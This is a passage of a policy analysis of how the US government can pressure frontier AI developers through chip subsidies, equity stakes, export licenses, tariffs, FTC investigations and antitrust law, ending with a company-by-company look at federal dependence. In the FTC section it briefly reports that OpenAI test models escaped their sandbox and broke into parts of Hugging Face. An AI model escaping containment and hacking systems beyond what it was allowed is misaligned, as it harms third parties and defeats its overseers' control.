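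By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion. Intel had received its entire $7.9 billion, and other recipients had received about $5.2 billion. GAO found that recipients had met every due date so far and that most payments matched the agreed amounts, so there is no sign that Commerce withheld factory subsidies to pressure anyone.

Commerce has treated recipients of research money much more harshly. In August 2025 it told Natcast, the nonprofit running a national chip research center, that its $7.4 billion award was void because the government had set up the organization illegally. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. Another recipient completed milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, was not paid for them and stopped work. Officials told GAO that they were aligning the awards with the administration's priorities. Factory owners are in a stronger position because they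 have signed construction schedules and much larger projects that the government wants, but they also have to wait for their money.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 President Trump attacked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as too conflicted to lead the company. A couple of weeks later the government agreed to buy about a tenth of Intel, as Fortune (2025) reported, paying an average of $20.47 a share for 433.3 million shares when the market price was $24.80. It paid with money it had already promised: $5.7 billion from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

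Intel (2025) described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no special access to information. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares and had no intention of meddling, according to Value the Markets' *Trump says Intel agreed to give US a stake in its company*. But Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with securities regulators, shows that the shares carry votes. The Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it may vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

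The government also got warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, Commerce can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the July 2026 share price of about $103, that would transfer roughly $20 billion from Intel's other shareholders to the government, which gives Intel a strong incentive to keep its factories.

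In exchange for the shares, however, Commerce gave up much of its leverage over Intel under the original award. It removed the unfinished milestones, declared all six projects complete and paid the remaining money. It can still delay the Secure Enclave payments, and if it never makes them, it keeps half of the shares set aside for them.

Senator Todd Young, a Republican who drafted the foundation of the Act, said the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company. The Act's text partly supports him, since it provides for direct funding, loans and loan guarantees but does not mention buying shares. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorized or void.

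Lutnick defended the purchase by saying, "We should get an equity stake for our money," as quoted in Granted AI's *The CHIPS Act Renegotiation*. Commerce could argue that it may attach conditions to an award and that Intel accepted this one freely. The stake was worth about $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026, which favors the administration so far but does not settle whether the purchase was legal. Courts may never decide that question, because Intel agreed to the deal and taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money.

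### Later stakes

Commerce has since made equity a normal part of new awards. It took shares in the magnet and minerals companies USA Rare Earth and Vulcan Elements, and in xLight, which is developing a light source for chipmaking. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department signed letters of intent with seven more companies for a combined $874 million, on the condition that it receive a minority stake in each. The largest amount, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries, whose earlier award of up to $1.575 billion did not require a stake.

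Frontier developers have no chip grants to convert into equity, but in June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly floating a plan for the leading AI companies to give the government 5% each (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

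A stake on Intel's terms would give officials little formal control over a developer, and it would give the government a financial reason not to damage the company. The greater risk for a developer is that officials would see rivals that gave the government shares as loyal and see its own refusal as disloyal.

### Nvidia's China sales

Nvidia gets no CHIPS Act money for factories, but it needs export licenses. In April 2025 the administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

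Lawyers quickly objected because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. The White House said at the time that Commerce was still working out the legal details. The best defense was that the companies had volunteered the money, although they could not easily refuse when they needed licenses to sell.

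The administration was more careful when it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. It required the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through the United States on their way to China, and charged a 25% tariff on them as imports, which the export clause does not prohibit. A court might still treat this as an export tax, but Nvidia wanted the sales and had little reason to sue.

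Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why. Beijing had been blocking most of the imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

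### Tariffs and American factories

The January tariff was narrow and exempted chips imported for data centers in the United States. That exemption is worth more to frontier developers than any subsidy. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost about $36 billion.

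A review due on July 1 could lead to the exemption's removal, but the administration had not published it by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Lutnick said that companies producing chips in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times 2026, *Lutnick*).

The administration uses the threat of chip tariffs to get factories built. Its January trade deal with Taiwan lets companies that are building American factories import chips without paying the tariff, up to a quota proportional to the capacity they are adding. In July TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the deal. TSMC's whole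 CHIPS award is about 2.5% of the $265 billion, so the company probably cares much more about tariffs than about its remaining grant payments.

### Could Commerce slow deliveries to one developer?

Commerce cannot use export licenses to block sales inside the United States. The CHIPS milestones that GAO describes cover buildings, equipment and production, not who gets the chips. TSMC would also struggle to single out most developers, because it delivers to chip designers and does not usually know whose data center an Nvidia chip will go to. Google is an exception because TSMC makes chips to Google's own designs.

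Nvidia would be the better target. Its newest chips are scarce, so it already decides which customers wait, and outsiders could hardly tell a delay requested by officials from an ordinary one. Nvidia also has a lot to lose. In November 2026 Commerce barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that this could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027. Officials who can grant exceptions to such rules do not need to threaten Nvidia explicitly.

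Nvidia also has leverage over the administration, which wants the company's sales abroad and its tariff revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so acting against them would hurt its own holdings.

A cloud host receives no factory grant either. It has more to fear from losing the tariff exemption or its federal cloud contracts, but cutting off a developer would mean breaking an agreement worth billions of dollars. Without an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, the host would need some other legal excuse for the breach. If officials made the request because of the developer's public statements, the request would also be the kind of indirect coercion the Supreme Court condemned in *Vullo*.

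There is no public report of Commerce asking Nvidia, TSMC or a cloud host to slow deliveries to a particular developer. The nearest attempt was Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which relied on the Pentagon's power as a customer rather than on subsidies or tariffs.

### Federal land, permits and power

Developers also get some direct federal help. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The same month Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centers. In October the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to write rules for connecting very large electricity users to the grid.

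A lease gives the government more say than a permit does, because a landlord can set conditions on how a tenant uses the site. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure would have set such a condition by requiring developers building on federal sites to evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. A later president could restore the requirement, which would apply to training itself.

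For now, developers can refuse federal land and build on private land, as SpaceXAI did in Tennessee. States and local utilities make most decisions about power connections there. The main federal permits cover matters such as wetlands, and state or local agencies usually issue air pollution permits. An official could delay a site that needs a federal permit, but the developer would often have other sites under construction.

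### The four tests for subsidies and tariffs

The Commerce Department can stop a payment in a day and the president can change a tariff within weeks, but the effects reach an AI developer slowly. A chip supplier that loses a grant might postpone a factory that would not have produced anything for years. A delivery slowdown would affect the developer sooner, but only once its next shipment was late.

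Tariffs could impose the largest cost, but nearly every developer would pay it. Google, Meta and the cloud hosts import large quantities of equipment, so a tariff meant to hurt Anthropic would also hurt companies that had done what officials wanted. Commerce could tie exemptions to each company's conduct, but it would then have to write down who qualifies and why.

These measures can delay the next data center or make it more expensive, but they can't stop a training run on chips that the developer or its host has already installed. They are therefore the weakest of the government's direct levers over training. A developer training on leased federal land would be more exposed to government pressure, depending on the terms of its lease.

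A supplier that lost a grant could sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that claims for terminated grant money generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order an agency to restore a grant. The developer at the end of the supply chain would have no contract to sue on. Judges also give presidents wide latitude over national-security tariffs under the trade law used in January, which is separate from the emergency law behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. A developer would have a better case if officials denied an exemption only to that developer while granting it to its competitors, especially if they had stated their reason.

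## Antitrust and consumer-protection investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department can investigate any frontier developer, including one that has no federal contracts and needs no export licenses. They do not have to show that the company broke a law before they start investigating.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, and they divide companies between them. In June 2024 they agreed that the Justice Department would handle Nvidia and the FTC would handle Microsoft and OpenAI. Only the FTC enforces the general federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. State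 attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but a recent Supreme Court decision left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### What a company pays before there is a case

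An investigation usually begins in earnest with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that an agency issues without asking a judge. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. After the FTC issues a demand, the company's lawyers have about two weeks to meet the staff and negotiate how much to hand over, and at most 20 days to ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand.

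The company must also stop deleting anything relevant. This "document hold" is awkward for an AI developer because its records include users' conversations. In a private copyright case in 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted more than four months.

Executives who have to testify spend days preparing with lawyers. They answer under oath, and anyone who later sues the company may try to use their testimony.

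An investigation can also delay acquisitions. Companies must notify both agencies of large deals and wait 30 days. If officials then ask for more information, the deal cannot close until about 30 days after both sides have supplied it, which often takes most of a year. Nvidia announced in April 2024 that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and completed the purchase at the end of December, after American and European reviews. Ferguson has warned companies that they risk making "your life more difficult" if they fight the FTC's new policy of challenging mergers only in federal court, Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported. He was talking about procedure, but a company with a deal under review might take the warning more broadly.

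Legal fees are the smallest part of an investigation's burden on a large developer. Suppose a developer pays 20 outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for 160 hours a month. The bill would be $3.2 million a month, or about $77 million over two years. Anthropic would take in that much in about 14 hours at the sales rate it reported before the June export controls. A small nonprofit could not pay such a bill, and one of the FTC's subjects is METR, a nonprofit research group that tests what AI models can do.

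A company that is selling shares has more to lose from an investigation, because it is liable to investors if its prospectus leaves out a material fact. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Investors can offer less for the shares long before the agency decides whether to bring a case.

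### The antitrust record

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their partnerships with one another. It used its power to collect information for studies, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. The staff report, published on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

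The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the developers' revenue, some consultation and control rights, and access to confidential technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for smaller rivals to obtain chips and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented from part of the report.

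The agencies have also investigated individual companies:

| Company | Agency | Subject | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | FTC | Software licensing, cloud services and AI | The FTC opened a broad inquiry in late 2024 and was questioning Microsoft's rivals in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | FTC | Its partnership with Microsoft | The FTC included it in the January 2025 study, which led to no immediate antitrust case |
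| Google | Justice Department | Search | A judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024 and restricted Google's contracts in September 2025, and both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| Google | Justice Department | Its 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI | Officials were examining in May 2025 whether Google had structured the deal to avoid merger review |
| Nvidia | Justice Department | Sales of AI chips | The inquiry became public in 2024, and no lawsuit followed in the next year |

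In November 2024, as part of its search case against Google, the Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it, and in March 2025 the department dropped the request. An antitrust case can therefore threaten a developer's funding even when nobody has accused the developer of wrongdoing.

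### The 2026 subpoenas

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but its spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, the day before.

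On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In 2023 the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand over data security and false statements about people, and no public charges followed in the next two years.

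On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its initial public offering to investors. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it did not name them.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A case about hacking would be harder to bring under consumer law, because the FTC would have to show that that incident, or a similar one, substantially injured consumers.

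### What officials have said about their reasons

A senior FTC official told reporters that the probe aimed to uncover the dangers AI might pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face incident, and that the incident made the matter more urgent. Ferguson has also suggested that developers who instruct AI agents to take part in security tests should be liable for any harm if the tests end in real hacks.

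He also said that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. His position is unusual because he is investigating whether the companies' products are dangerous while accusing them of exaggerating the danger. The two views are compatible if he thinks the companies are careless with current models and self-interested about future rules.

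The public evidence does not show whether the investigation is also meant to punish anyone. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began before the Hugging Face incident, so it predates Anthropic's September call for an AI slowdown and cannot be retaliation for it. It could still be connected to Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, since both disputes were under way by June.

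The FTC sent OpenAI the same kind of demand even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which counts against that explanation. The incidents were also real, and a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its chatbot's safety on the day the FTC sent its demands. METR's inclusion looks odd in a consumer case, but the agency may want it as a witness, because outside testers can know things about a model that its developer has not published.

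There is only weak evidence that officials are singling out Anthropic, which had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The best evidence is the timing of the demand for testimony, but that is a single coincidence of dates, and the FTC had planned to question executives since September.

### Permission to slow down

Antitrust law also gives the government leverage over AI firms. Companies that agree with one another to develop AI more slowly may be breaking the law, so the government can help or hinder them by deciding whether to permit such agreements.

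The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among leading competitors to delay better products could clearly qualify, and a good motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

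On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Within days, OpenAI said it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported.

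Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they could be talking about different activities. Companies take little legal risk when they share test methods or warn each other about a security flaw, but a lot when they agree on when to train or release their next models. Miller, a lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, was more worried that fear of antitrust scrutiny would deter even beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

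On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. They say the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking for regulation.

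The case looks weak on the public facts. Public support for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out, and the First Amendment generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. The plaintiffs would also have to show what the slowdown cost them. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect triple damages, and if the case survives its early stages, the companies will have to hand over their private messages about pacing.

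The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but the letter does not bind states or prevent a private suit like this one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in such letters or other guidance. One cited a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, quoted them anonymously and did not publish a count, so the report does not show how common these views are among antitrust experts.

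Useful guidance may be slow to arrive. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still rewriting them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already let the president grant something stronger. It allows him to approve voluntary agreements among competitors, and a company that follows one has a defense against federal, state and private antitrust suits. FEMA used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Section 708 remains in force even if most of the Act expires. To use it, officials would have to find a threat to national defense, and the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, would have to find that no less restrictive arrangement would work.

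For now they seem unlikely to try. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley also rejected any exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies as seeking a broad exemption, much more than Amodei had publicly requested. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026), published in the liberal magazine *Washington Monthly*, also called the request a ruse.

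Enforcers can also use antitrust law against cooperation that the White House dislikes. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that political appointees ordered the investigation the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The division's chief had defended the investigation as ordinary enforcement. The department closed the case without action in February 2020, and the carmakers completed their agreements with California that summer.

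### Do companies behave differently under investigation?

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The next month Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. It was also under pressure from parents' lawsuits. The change had a relatively small effect on its business because minors made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive.

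Google, by contrast, kept paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine after the Justice Department began investigating its search business in 2019. Its payments to Apple alone reached about $20 billion in 2022. It gave up exclusive contracts only after a judge barred them in September 2025. The defaults protected Google's main source of income, so even a long investigation was cheaper than changing course.

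In other cases, it is harder to tell whether an investigation influenced a company's decision. Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, weeks after the news that the FTC would examine the two companies. Microsoft said the seat was no longer necessary because OpenAI's new board had made enough progress. The seat was also easy to give up because it carried no vote, and regulators in Europe and Britain were looking at the partnership too.

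OpenAI's decision on September 28, 2026, to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence. It came two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation and two weeks before the subpoenas. OpenAI may have known that officials were asking questions, but the model had also done badly in safety tests, which would be enough to explain the decision.

These cases are few, but they suggest that an investigation works best when the conduct being investigated is worth little to the company. A frontier developer's next model is worth more to it than almost anything else, so it would probably keep training while its lawyers responded to the FTC, but it might make fewer public claims about safety or keep fewer written records.

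### How strong a lever is an investigation?

Officials can send a demand for documents in a day, but they usually need months to collect them and often years to decide whether to sue. An investigation is a small burden for a frontier developer, except during a merger or share sale.

An investigation cannot stop a training run, but a case that follows might, because the FTC can ask a judge for an injunction, and companies that settle often accept orders lasting 20 years. Some of these orders have covered AI models. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and required it to delete the models it had built with their photos. A similar order could require a frontier developer to test models before training larger ones, but only if the developer accepted the terms or lost in court.

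A company can refuse an agency's demand for documents without immediate penalty, but judges usually enforce the demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court set this lenient standard in 1950. A developer seeking investors may decide that a public fight over the documents would look worse than handing them over.

Retaliation is the strongest ground for resisting an investigation. In August 2025 a judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, finding that it was likely punishment for the group's speech. In May 2026 another federal court held that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is sharply critical of Ferguson. The FTC sued the nonprofit a month later.

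## How much each developer depends on Washington

The FTC can investigate almost any company, but most of the government's other forms of leverage work only on a company that needs something from an agency. The five frontier developers need different things. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which earns about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies. Google and Meta earn little from agencies relative to their size, and they train models mostly on computers they own. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn little from agencies, but they rent most of their computing from companies that do business with the federal government.

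A developer depends on Washington directly if an agency can withhold a payment, a license or a clearance from it. It depends indirectly if an agency can do the same to its cloud host, chip supplier or investor, which then has a reason to treat the developer worse.

### What companies have to disclose

American companies do not have to publish their federal revenue, but listed companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, and the accounting rules count the whole federal government as one customer. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reported no federal customer of that size in their annual reports for 2024 or, in Microsoft's case, for the year to June 2025, so each probably earns less than a tenth of its revenue from Washington. This limit is approximate because sales through resellers may not count toward the 10%.

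OpenAI's accounts are not public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

In the table, the investigations are those publicly known by November 2026, and "MW" and "GW" are megawatts and gigawatts.

| Company | Federal revenue | Classified work | Revenue from abroad | Gulf capacity | Open federal investigations and cases | Other federal ties |
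| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Total unknown; the 2025 Pentagon agreement allowed at most about 0.15% of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate | Top Secret facility clearance; excluded from Pentagon systems since March 2026 | About a third (2025) | None of its own known | FTC consumer investigation (demands sent October 2026) | Export controls on two models in June 2026 |
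| OpenAI | Total unknown; the 2025 Pentagon award allowed at most 1.5% of 2025 revenue | Agreement since February 2026 | Unknown | Stargate UAE: 200 MW due in 2026, 1 GW planned, shared with others | FTC consumer investigation (demands sent October 2026) | Draft prospectus at the Securities and Exchange Commission (June 2026) |
| Google | Total unknown, under 10% (2024) | Pentagon cloud contract (2022); AI agreement (April 2026) | 51% (2024) | Unknown; approved for license-free chips in the UAE | Justice Department search case, on appeal in 2026 | Court limits on its search contracts |
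| Meta | Total unknown, under 10% (2024) and probably near zero | Not among the companies the Pentagon approved in May 2026 | 62% (2024, outside the US and Canada) | Unknown; approved for license-free chips in the UAE | FTC appeal over Instagram and WhatsApp (2026); FTC chatbot study (2025) | FTC privacy order lasting 20 years (2020) |
| SpaceXAI (as part of SpaceX) | About $3.7bn, or 20% (2025) | AI agreement (February 2026); classified satellite launches | Unknown | 50 MW first stage planned in Saudi Arabia | FTC chatbot study (2025) | Launch and radio spectrum licenses |
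| Microsoft | Total unknown, under 10% (year to June 2025) | Pentagon cloud contract (2022); AI agreement (May 2026) | 49% (year to June 2025) | About 26,000 H100-equivalents licensed in the UAE by late 2025 | FTC antitrust inquiry (opened 2024) | Chip export licenses |
| Amazon | Total unknown, under 10% (2024) | Pentagon cloud contract (2022); AI agreement (May 2026) | 31% (2024) | Data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, size unknown | FTC antitrust suit, with a trial due in February 2027 | Plans to build data centers for agencies |

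### SpaceXAI and its parent's rockets

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies accounted for one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts the total at $18.67 billion, including revenue from xAI and the social network X before SpaceX owned them, so the federal share was about $3.7 billion.

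Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) divides SpaceX's 2025 revenue into $11.4 billion for Connectivity, which is mainly the Starlink satellite internet service, $4 billion for Space and $3.2 billion for AI. Washington paid SpaceX $3.7 billion that year, more than the AI business earned from all its customers. xAI's Pentagon agreement allowed at most $100 million a year on average, less than 3% of the $3.7 billion. Nearly all of the rest must come from rockets and satellites.

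The AI business also depends on its parent's other businesses for money. Semafor reported that Starlink made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, while the AI arm lost $1.2 billion. Threatening the Grok contract would give an official little influence over how SpaceXAI trains or releases its models, but threatening the parent's launches would give much more.

An official could pressure SpaceX without canceling a contract, because the company needs licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch rockets and from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio spectrum. Its Space and Connectivity businesses, which cannot operate without these licenses, brought in about 82% of its revenue.

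The government depends on SpaceX too, which makes it harder to cancel the company's contracts. NASA uses its capsules to carry astronauts, and the Pentagon uses its rockets to launch military satellites. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump suggested ending his companies' contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them. Delaying a launch license would be easier than cancelling a contract. SpaceX told investors that its government relationships are important, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

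### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each afford to lose any single federal contract. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which they share with Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion from December 2022 to June 2028, or about $1.6 billion a year. Google receives only part of that, but even if it won every order, the contract would provide 0.4% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion. This figure excludes contracts with intelligence and civilian agencies, but those would have to be very large to matter to Alphabet.

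Google's greater exposure is in court. The Justice Department won its search case against the company and, in 2025, a second case over its advertising technology. The restrictions on Google's search contracts also covered its Gemini assistant, so remedies in such cases can affect how AI products are distributed. Google is also exposed to tariffs because it imports servers, and to BIS because it exports chips. It can resist any one of these agencies for years, but a company that deals with all of them will usually prefer to avoid a conflict with the White House.

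Microsoft probably sells more to the government than Google does, because most agencies use its office software. In September 2025 the GSA estimated that a new discount agreement could save agencies $3.1 billion in its first year, which suggests that they spend several billion dollars a year on Microsoft products. If they spent $6 billion, that would be about 2% of Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in the year to June 2025. This spending figure is a rough guess, since the GSA may have counted free products that agencies would not have bought. Like SpaceX, Microsoft has some protection because the government could not easily stop using its products.

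Amazon plans the largest new investment in serving federal customers. In November 2025 it said it would spend up to $50 billion on data centers for government agencies, and it already has a National Security Agency cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Data centers built for classified information would lose much of their value if those agencies stopped buying. Amazon's total federal revenue is unknown, but the plan gives officials leverage over its future income as well as its current sales.

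### Meta

Meta has the least to lose as a federal supplier. It gives away its Llama models, including to agencies and military contractors, and earns nearly all its money from advertising. It has no large federal contract to lose, so it would suffer little if the Pentagon refused to buy from it.

In 2024 Meta earned $101.3 billion of its $164.5 billion in revenue, or 62%, from customers outside the United States and Canada. It does not need export licenses to show advertisements abroad, but tariffs can reduce its revenue. About $18.4 billion, or 11% of the total, came from China, mostly from Chinese companies advertising to people elsewhere. Some of those companies cut their American advertising in 2025 when the administration raised tariffs on their parcels. Tariffs on Chinese retailers can therefore cost Meta more than all its federal business is worth.

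Meta and Google also want Washington's help against foreign governments. In February 2025 Trump directed officials to consider tariffs on countries that impose digital taxes or fines on American technology companies. The administration can pressure these companies by withdrawing that help, which requires no order they could challenge in court.

Publishing model weights makes Meta less exposed to export controls after a release but more exposed before it. The export rules generally do not apply to published software, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But a letter sent before publication would have a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's June letter, because Meta would be giving foreigners the weights themselves. The voluntary review of new models could give officials a chance to act before a release if Meta took part.

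Meta is also subject to a 20-year FTC privacy order, which it accepted in a $5 billion settlement. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy program complied with the order. Two years later, the FTC had not adopted the change. Because Meta has almost no federal contracts, this restriction would be the government's most direct way to delay the release of a Meta model, though not its training.

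### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of about $25 million a quarter if spread evenly, or 0.15% of that revenue. Anthropic also had civilian agencies and federal contractors as customers, but they would have had to spend $850 million a quarter, 34 times the Pentagon's ceiling, to provide 5% of its revenue.

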